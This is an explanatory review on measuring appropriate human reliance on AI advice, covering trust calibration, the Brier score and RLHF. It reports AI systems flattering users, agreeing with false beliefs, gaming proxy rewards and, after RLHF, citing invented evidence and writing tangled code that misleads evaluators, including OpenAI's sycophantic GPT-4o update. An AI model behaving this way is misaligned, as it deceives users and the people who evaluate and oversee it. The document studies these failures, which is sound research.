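# Appropriate-reliance metrics as an alternative to maximizing trust in AI

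## Trust, reliance and what a training objective must be able to score

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when, and only when, the advice deserves it. The idea comes from the study of automation, where researchers had to explain why people relied on machines both too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See collected these cases in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust, and argued that designers should support trust that matches what a machine can do.

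Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier studies mostly looked for ways to maximise trust, acceptance or compliance, all of which amount to getting people to follow more of the advice. That makes sense if the advice is nearly perfect, or if the adviser's owner profits from every client who complies. It makes less sense for systems that err, because a physician who would have found a cancer unaided can miss it by following wrong AI advice. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that reward reliance only where the advice deserves it. They disagree about when it does, and it is a separate question whether developers could use any of these measures as a training objective.

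### An attitude and an act

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice, whatever the person feels about the system. Lee and See connect the two through a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can also affect whether a person relies on a system, so trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They use the term calibration for how well a person's trust matches the system's real capability.

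Trust and reliance can occur separately. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) give the example of COMPAS, a system that classifies criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. A judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience may still base a sentence on its output, either because there is no alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility. Conversely, a client who generally trusts a bank adviser may ignore a recommendation they conclude is mistaken, and an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may not have time to switch it on.

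The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives one estimate of how far trust and reliance diverge in practice. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in an AI system and their willingness to believe it, and their scores had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. People who reported more trust did follow more recommendations, but the scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system, as one would expect of people who check its recommendations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Part of the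 reason may be that people have other motives for relying on a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload.

Trust also has more than one source. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) separates cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which arises from warmth, empathy and emotional bonds. Anyone with the system's record can check a judgement of competence, but no record shows how much warmth towards a system would be the right amount. Competence and warmth both affect how much people trust a language model, though competence had a far larger effect in the experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026).

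### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the advice experiment

Over-reliance is following advice that one should have rejected, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse. In the simplest version of both definitions, whether a person should have followed the advice depends only on whether it was correct.

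Even on that version, an observer who sees only the advice and the final decision will miss a good deal. Suppose the AI recommends "yes" and the person says "yes". The person may have deferred to the AI, or may have held that view all along. Schemmer and colleagues add that it makes an ethical difference whether bad advice talked somebody out of a correct answer or merely confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway. To tell these situations apart, researchers borrowed a design from the study of human advice, where it goes by the name of the judge-advisor system. It has three steps:

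1. The person sees the case and gives an answer without help (the initial answer).
2. The person sees the AI's advice.
3. The person answers again, and may keep or change the initial answer.

A person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them, the AI agrees with the person's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out of their measure of reliance because nobody can tell whose judgement determined the final answer. In the other four, where the AI disagrees, Eckhardt and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping an incorrect answer despite correct advice.

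The design has become standard; Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies. However, it requires people to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, which they seldom do when they ask a chatbot a question outside the laboratory.

The usual reason for wanting appropriate reliance is complementary performance, in which a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the idea in terms of losses, where a loss is a measure of error such as the share of cases answered wrongly. Complementary performance requires

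$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\ L_{\text{AI}}).$$

Beating the unaided person is therefore not enough. The bar is the better of the two, and teams often fail to clear it: *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better party alone. It is possible to clear it, though. In the experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with suggestions from a language model and scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, people without the model and the model without people. That is a gain of about 10 per cent. (All three arrangements also had the output of a conventional ordering algorithm to work from.)

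Whether a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two depends on what kind of mistakes the AI makes. If its errors have no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Either way, the team does no better than its more accurate member. The person can improve on that only where the errors are systematic and they can recognise cases in which the AI's advice is weaker.

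### A worked example

The measures in later sections are easier to compare using one set of numbers. In this example, a person and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes/no questions. The questions are of two types, A and B, which anyone can tell apart. Their answers before the person sees any advice are as follows.

| Type of case | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Both wrong | Total |
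|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 26 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50 |
| All | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 100 |

The AI alone is right in 80 cases and the person alone in 70. The AI does much better than the person on type A, where it is right 48 times to the person's 32, and somewhat worse on type B, where it is right 32 times to the person's 38. Its errors are therefore systematic in the sense just described, and a person who noticed the difference could use it.

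The person then sees the AI's advice and answers again. The person keeps the shared answer wherever the two already agreed, including the six cases in which both were wrong. That leaves 38 disagreements. In the 24 where only the AI was right, the person switches to the AI's answer 12 times and keeps the wrong answer 12 times. In the 14 where only the person was right, the person keeps the right answer 10 times and gives it up 4 times. The person ends with 56 + 12 + 10 = 78 right answers, up from 70 without the advice. Copying the AI every time would have given 80, so the pair falls short of complementary performance.

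### From measuring a system to training one

Everything so far concerns finished systems, where a researcher watches people use an AI model as it is and computes a score. Training instead starts with a score, called the training objective, and changes the model to increase it.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the principle with a thermostat that learns by trial and error. At each moment it can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, training makes rewarded choices more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The designer wants a comfortable room, but only the reward shapes what the thermostat learns. If the sensor hung next to the heater, the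 thermostat would learn to keep the sensor at 70 degrees, even if the rest of the room were cold.

With a language model, the choice is a whole response to a user's request, and the reward is normally one number for that response. Training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The designer decides where the number comes from, and a prediction of human approval is a very common source.

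Training this way requires many more scores than an evaluation does, and each score must apply to a single response. Schemmer and colleagues could test their measure on 200 participants, but the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used 31,000 prompts, and every response in such a stage needs a score. A percentage computed over a whole experiment is of little direct use in training because it does not show which responses should become more likely and which less.

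The other demand is harder to meet. The score has to remain a good guide while training pushes it upwards, and many scores do not. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the share of advice that people follow might be a fair sign of quality across a set of finished systems, since people have some ability to notice bad advice. But a model trained to raise that share could do so by giving better advice, by sounding more confident, or by telling people what they already believe. Training favours whatever raises the score, so the link between following and quality, which held among systems that nobody had trained on the score, can break.

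Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at what the score measures, even on new examples, but the score doesn't quite measure what the designer wanted. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how performance on the true goal typically improves with the score for a while, then falls as further training keeps raising the score. The paper shows that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments. Designers can limit the damage by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, but Lambert thinks the problem can never fully go away when the reward is itself a learned approximation.

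*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a substitute score. By the end of training, gains in that score were no longer associated with correct answers. The model's responses became longer, used more citations and jargon, and no longer gave a definite conclusion. On 84 held-out questions, the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the entire drop in accuracy. The model may well have kept its legal ability, since accuracy rose slightly among the questions it did answer, though there were few of those.

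Measures of reliance are exposed to the same trouble in a particular way. They score what a person does, and a model under training can change what the person does by means other than being right. Any defence has to come from the facts against which the measure checks the person's behaviour, that is, from the ground truth. The measures proposed so far draw on different combinations of the following:

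- The system's average accuracy. In the worked example this is 80 in 100. A developer can estimate it from a sample of questions with known answers.
- Its accuracy by type of case, here 48 in 50 for type A and 32 in 50 for type B. This takes a tested sample of each type and some way of telling the types apart.
- A case-level label for each answer, meaning a record of whether that answer, in that case, was right. Medicine and programming often allow one, sooner or later. Ibrahim and colleagues note that life choices and ethical judgements lack clear benchmarks of correctness, which makes over-reliance in those areas hard even to detect.
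- The person's initial answer, which exists only if somebody asked for it before showing the advice.
- The probability that each party is right, given what could be seen at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, want this because following the wrong party is a small lapse when the two were about equally likely to be right and a serious one when they were not.
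- The payoffs, or what each kind of right and wrong answer is worth. The worked example counts every right answer equally, but a missed tumour and an unnecessary scan are not equally bad.

A developer can test average accuracy, or accuracy by type, in advance, but the figures will go out of date as training changes the model. An answer key can provide case-level labels when questions have one correct answer, but it does not include what a particular person would have said without the advice.

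## Training a model to be liked and trusted

A developer can train a model on human ratings without knowing any of these facts. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a response for the impression it makes on the person judging it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

1. The model writes two responses to the same prompt.
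2. A human rater picks the one they prefer.
3. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model. It gives every response a number, and the numbers predict which response raters will pick.
4. Developers train the language model to write responses with high numbers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is

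$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

If raters pick one response over another three times in four, for example, the two rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula has no term for whether either response is right. Training uses the raters' impressions as labels, so it needs no answer key. The reward rises with whatever raters prefer, whether that is correctness, length or flattery.

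The worked example shows some of what such a reward leaves out. Suppose the person approves of an AI answer whenever they accept it. They accept all 62 answers that match their own and 16 of the 38 that don't, so the AI earns approval 78 times in 100. (The person also finishes with 78 right answers, but that is a coincidence.) Ten of the approved answers are wrong, and 12 of the 22 rejected ones are right. A model that repeated whatever the person already thought would earn approval 100 times in 100, but the person would get 70 questions right, the same number as with no advice.

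### The case for ratings

Developers still have good reasons to use ratings, including cost. The best judges of a difficult answer are experts with unlimited time, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such expert judgements are too expensive for large-scale training. Ratings also cover requests that have no answer key, such as a letter of condolence or advice about a quarrel.

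Trust can also be too low. The paper mill operators lost out by rejecting useful controllers, as did the person in the worked example by rejecting 12 right answers. More persuasive answers in those 12 cases would have earned the model more approval and left the person better informed. Training for approval therefore does some good wherever people are too suspicious.

Ratings also carry information about quality. When Wen and colleagues asked experienced programmers to judge computer programs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. That is well short of perfect, but still worth using if a developer has nothing better. However, the correlation may weaken once a model trains on the ratings.

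### How training enlarges a small preference

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts how Sharma and colleagues looked for its origin in existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Raters who share the user's mistake have no reason to mark a response down for repeating it.

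Shapira and colleagues work out what training does with such a preference. In the idealised case, where training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model, the new probability of each response is

$$\pi_{\beta}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before training and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards reward.

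Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeing response 60 times in 100, so its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. The model agrees 27 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 65 per cent with $\beta = 5$. With $\beta = 10$ it agrees 94 per cent of the time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60 per cent of the time.

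By the same arithmetic, if raters had preferred the correction 60 times in 100, training with $\beta = 5$ would have cut agreement from 20 per cent to about 3. Training on approval therefore makes a model more truthful where raters favour the truth. It has little effect where the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because it multiplies a number that is already close to zero.

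However, real responses don't all earn the same reward, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Even if corrections score higher on average, a few agreeing responses may score extremely well. Under strong training, those few can dominate and increase sycophancy. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common, and that the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered.

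One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. But sycophancy here means agreement with a *false* belief, so measuring it still requires some ground truth, in the form of prompts on which someone has already established that the user is wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

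OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company scores responses with several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

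OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tried alone. The company did not report training the same update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from that signal.

The failure of the tests is better documented. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward relied on the same kind of evidence, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would be expected to do well in the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have shown why, and it released the model because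 users had reacted well. It later described this as the wrong call.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could help when users later notice the consequences of bad advice, but it would help less when they never find out that the advice was bad.

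### When wrong answers become more convincing

Excessive flattery is easy to see, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Wen and colleagues had already investigated whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at spotting its wrong answers, a problem that would be harder to notice.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. The models were small for the time, with about seven billion parameters each.

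The team tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question. The other came from general preferences gathered on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. It chose this stand-in because programmers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

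People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts. In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after |
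|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain it, since evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests for them.

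Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often nonsensical or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, they were consistent and cited invented evidence that evaluators found persuasive. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs now tended to pass.

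Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewards that shared the evaluators' weaknesses, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment covers two tasks, and people had only a few minutes to check work that they might examine more carefully if it mattered to them. The programming result rests on ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment shows that approval and correctness can diverge under ordinary training, but not how far they diverge in a current commercial model, which is trained on many signals, including correctness.

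### Training for warmth

Developers can also make a model likeable without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

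The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They report that warmth raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, so the upper end of that range must come from particular models and kinds of message. Even 7 points is a large increase for models whose original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent.

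The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user put forward a wrong answer. Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief. Most of them still did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This makes warmth the likely cause, although the warm and cold examples may have differed in other ways. Warm responses were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

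The training did not reward these models for agreeing with anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, so training a model towards one moves it away from the other. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less candid, and they propose training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. The study did not measure whether anyone believed the warm models' mistakes.

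### Do people trust a model that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured trust directly in two experiments about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be at fault, and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

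People trusted the flattering version more in both experiments. Their confidence in its capability and reliability was 6 per cent higher in the imagined disputes and 8 per cent higher in the live conversations. Their belief in its integrity, including its truthfulness, was 6 and 9 per cent higher. They rated its responses 9 per cent better, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. They also became more convinced they were in the right, by 62 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the live ones, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

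The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed that the response came from a human. Flattery swayed their judgement of the dispute about equally whether they thought it came from a human or an AI, and it had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. People therefore did not seem to discount the praise because it was flattery. In the earlier paper, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the one that did not flatter them.

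The live experiment is imperfect evidence about flattery because its comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault. Part of the difference in trust may reflect annoyance at a critic, and a balanced adviser might have earned as much trust as the flatterer. Also, nobody knows who was in the wrong in those real quarrels, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved it. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on this point because the flattering response contradicted the forum's verdict.

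The effects on trust were also modest, at roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Trust can still depend largely on competence, which mattered far more than warmth in the experiment on anthropomorphism, so these results don't show that trust is a bad guide in general. But a developer who compared the two versions by ratings of trust, quality or willingness to return would have chosen the flattering one every time, including in the disputes where it gave the less defensible advice.

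## Lee and See's test: does trust match what the system can do?

People trusted the flattering chatbot more, but a trust rating can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake unless it is compared with what the system can do. Lee and See proposed this comparison in 2004, and the first item in their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

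Lee and See explain calibration with a graph that has the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, and calibration is how close a person's trust comes to that line. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead people to misuse the system, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead them to leave a useful system idle. The term "calibration" came from earlier work on automation by Muir (1987) and by Lee and Moray (1994).

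Resolution, which Lee and See took from Cohen and colleagues (1998), is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability come with only small differences in trust. If someone trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one, their trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average.

Trust has high functional specificity when a person has a separate level of trust for each part or function of a system, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including those caused by a new situation. Specificity does not guarantee resolution. For example, a person might have a separate level of trust for each of a system's ten functions, all between 75 and 80 per cent, even though the functions range from useless to flawless.

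In the experiments that Lee and See review, operators did not lose trust in similar, independent controllers when one automatic controller developed a fault. Their trust thus showed a good deal of functional specificity. Language models may make such distinctions harder because they answer every kind of question with the same fluency. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* reports on research into how people generalise from one ability to another. For example, people might assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also constructs sentences well. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

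Trust also takes time to adjust. After a fault, operators' trust fell gradually, and it recovered gradually once the fault was gone. Lee and Moray described this with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the level that the system's current capability justifies, and $\tau$ is a time constant. Suppose a system's accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent, and $\tau$ is ten interactions. After ten interactions the person's trust is still at about 67 per cent. A smaller $\tau$ means higher temporal specificity. An equation of this type accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance.

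A person's general tendency to trust is a poor guide to any of these qualities. In one experiment on a system with constant reliability, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. They recommend that designers show the system's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to trust it appropriately.

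### From a concept to a number

The 2004 paper gives no formula for calibration, resolution or specificity. Its graph has no units, and there is no obvious way to equate a questionnaire score of five out of seven with an accuracy of 80 per cent.

For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that tried to calibrate people's trust. They excluded studies that, for example, only compared trust with and without an explanation, because you can't judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. Many of the remaining studies assumed that trust should be higher for a more reliable system, which tests the direction of a change in trust but not its size. They found no field studies among the 96, and concluded that the way studies measure calibration often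 limits what their results can mean.

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales, which to their knowledge nobody had done empirically. Players of their game sort puzzle pieces with a robot called Otto, which can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time. They choose what share of the work to give Otto and rate their trust in it every 20 pieces. This gives a number for each of the three measures, but saying that trust of 50 is right for a robot that sorts 50 per cent requires a further assumption.

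One way to avoid that assumption is to ask people for the probability that an answer is right. This can be compared directly with accuracy because both have the same units. However, Lee and See identify three bases for trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A stated probability covers only performance, so it measures a narrower idea of trust.

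### The Brier score and its three parts

Weather forecasters have long had to judge stated probabilities, and their standard tool is the Brier score. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a person gives to the AI's answer being right in case $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ cases, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

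In 1973 the meteorologist Murphy split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the cases by the probability stated, so that the person states $P_k$ in $n_k$ cases, and let $a_k$ be the share of those cases in which the AI is right. If $\bar{a}$ is the AI's accuracy over all cases, then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

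Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a small value is good. Resolution is large when the person's probabilities sort the cases into groups where the AI does much better or much worse than average. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right.

In the worked example, the AI is right in 96 per cent of type A cases and 64 per cent of type B cases, or 80 per cent overall. Uncertainty is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for everyone. The table compares five people, who each state one probability that the AI is right for type A and one for type B.

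| Stated for A / B | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 96% / 64% | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 |
| 90% / 70% | 0.0036 | 0.0256 | 0.1380 |
| 64% / 96% | 0.1024 | 0.0256 | 0.2368 |

A developer who maximised trust would aim for the 100/100 user, who scores worse than someone who just states the average. The 80/80 user is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because they answer 80 per cent for every question. The 96/64 user has the best score possible for someone who knows only the type of question.

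The 90/70 user shows that Murphy's resolution differs from Lee and See's. The AI's accuracy differs by 32 points between the two types, but this user's trust differs by only 20. On the 2004 graph, this compressed trust is imperfect resolution. Murphy's formula counts the compression as a reliability error instead, and it gives the 90/70 user the same resolution as the 96/64 user because both separate the two types equally well.

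Murphy's resolution does not depend on the actual numbers forecast, so the 64/96 user, who trusts the AI most where it is weakest, also gets the maximum score. This makes sense for weather forecasts because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, reliability can always be corrected statistically but resolution cannot. If a forecaster says 90 when the true figure is 96, and 70 when it is 64, anyone with the records can correct the forecasts. If the forecaster gives the same number in both cases, no correction to that number can tell them apart.

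Compression matters to a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot in a way that it may not to a weather service, because the person has no statistician to translate their feelings of trust. The full Brier score penalises compression, but a researcher who reported only Murphy's resolution would miss it.

### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected such probabilities for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

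The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They measured calibration error and discrimination. For calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This resembles Murphy's reliability term but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, so the 90/70 user would have an error of 0.06. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

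| | Calibration error: model | People, normal explanations | People, matched wording | Discrimination: model | People, normal explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With normal explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and it was large for all three models. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, whose accuracy people mostly overestimated, but small for GPT-4o.

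The choice of questions may have contributed to the overestimates. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on 63 per cent of the trivia questions in the experiment but 85 per cent of a larger sample. People who expected its usual accuracy would have looked too trusting. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also overestimated PaLM2, which was almost as accurate on the selected questions (50 per cent) as on the full set (51 per cent).

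Another part of the study varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", and they came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the short explanations had a median of 34 words and the long ones 115. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

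The columns for matched wording cover responses in which the stated certainty agreed with the model's internal confidence. Both measures improved for every model. The researchers selected these cases from the existing responses rather than running an experiment in which the wording always matched. They used cut-off points chosen to give good results on the same data, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination, still better than with normal explanations.

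Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make a model sound more confident than its internal probabilities warrant, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has given an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. The study did not test either idea.

### The facts a developer would need

Overall calibration is the easiest of Lee and See's tests to run because it requires only the system's average accuracy, but that average has to come from the questions a given user asks. Someone whose questions are four-fifths type B gets right answers about 70 per cent of the time, so an accurate claim of "80 per cent on average" would lead them to trust the AI too much.

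Measuring resolution and functional specificity requires knowing the system's accuracy on each type of question. Estimating an accuracy of around 80 per cent to within five points takes about 250 questions with known answers, so ten types would take about 2,500. Measuring temporal specificity requires the same estimates for different times and situations, which takes still more questions.

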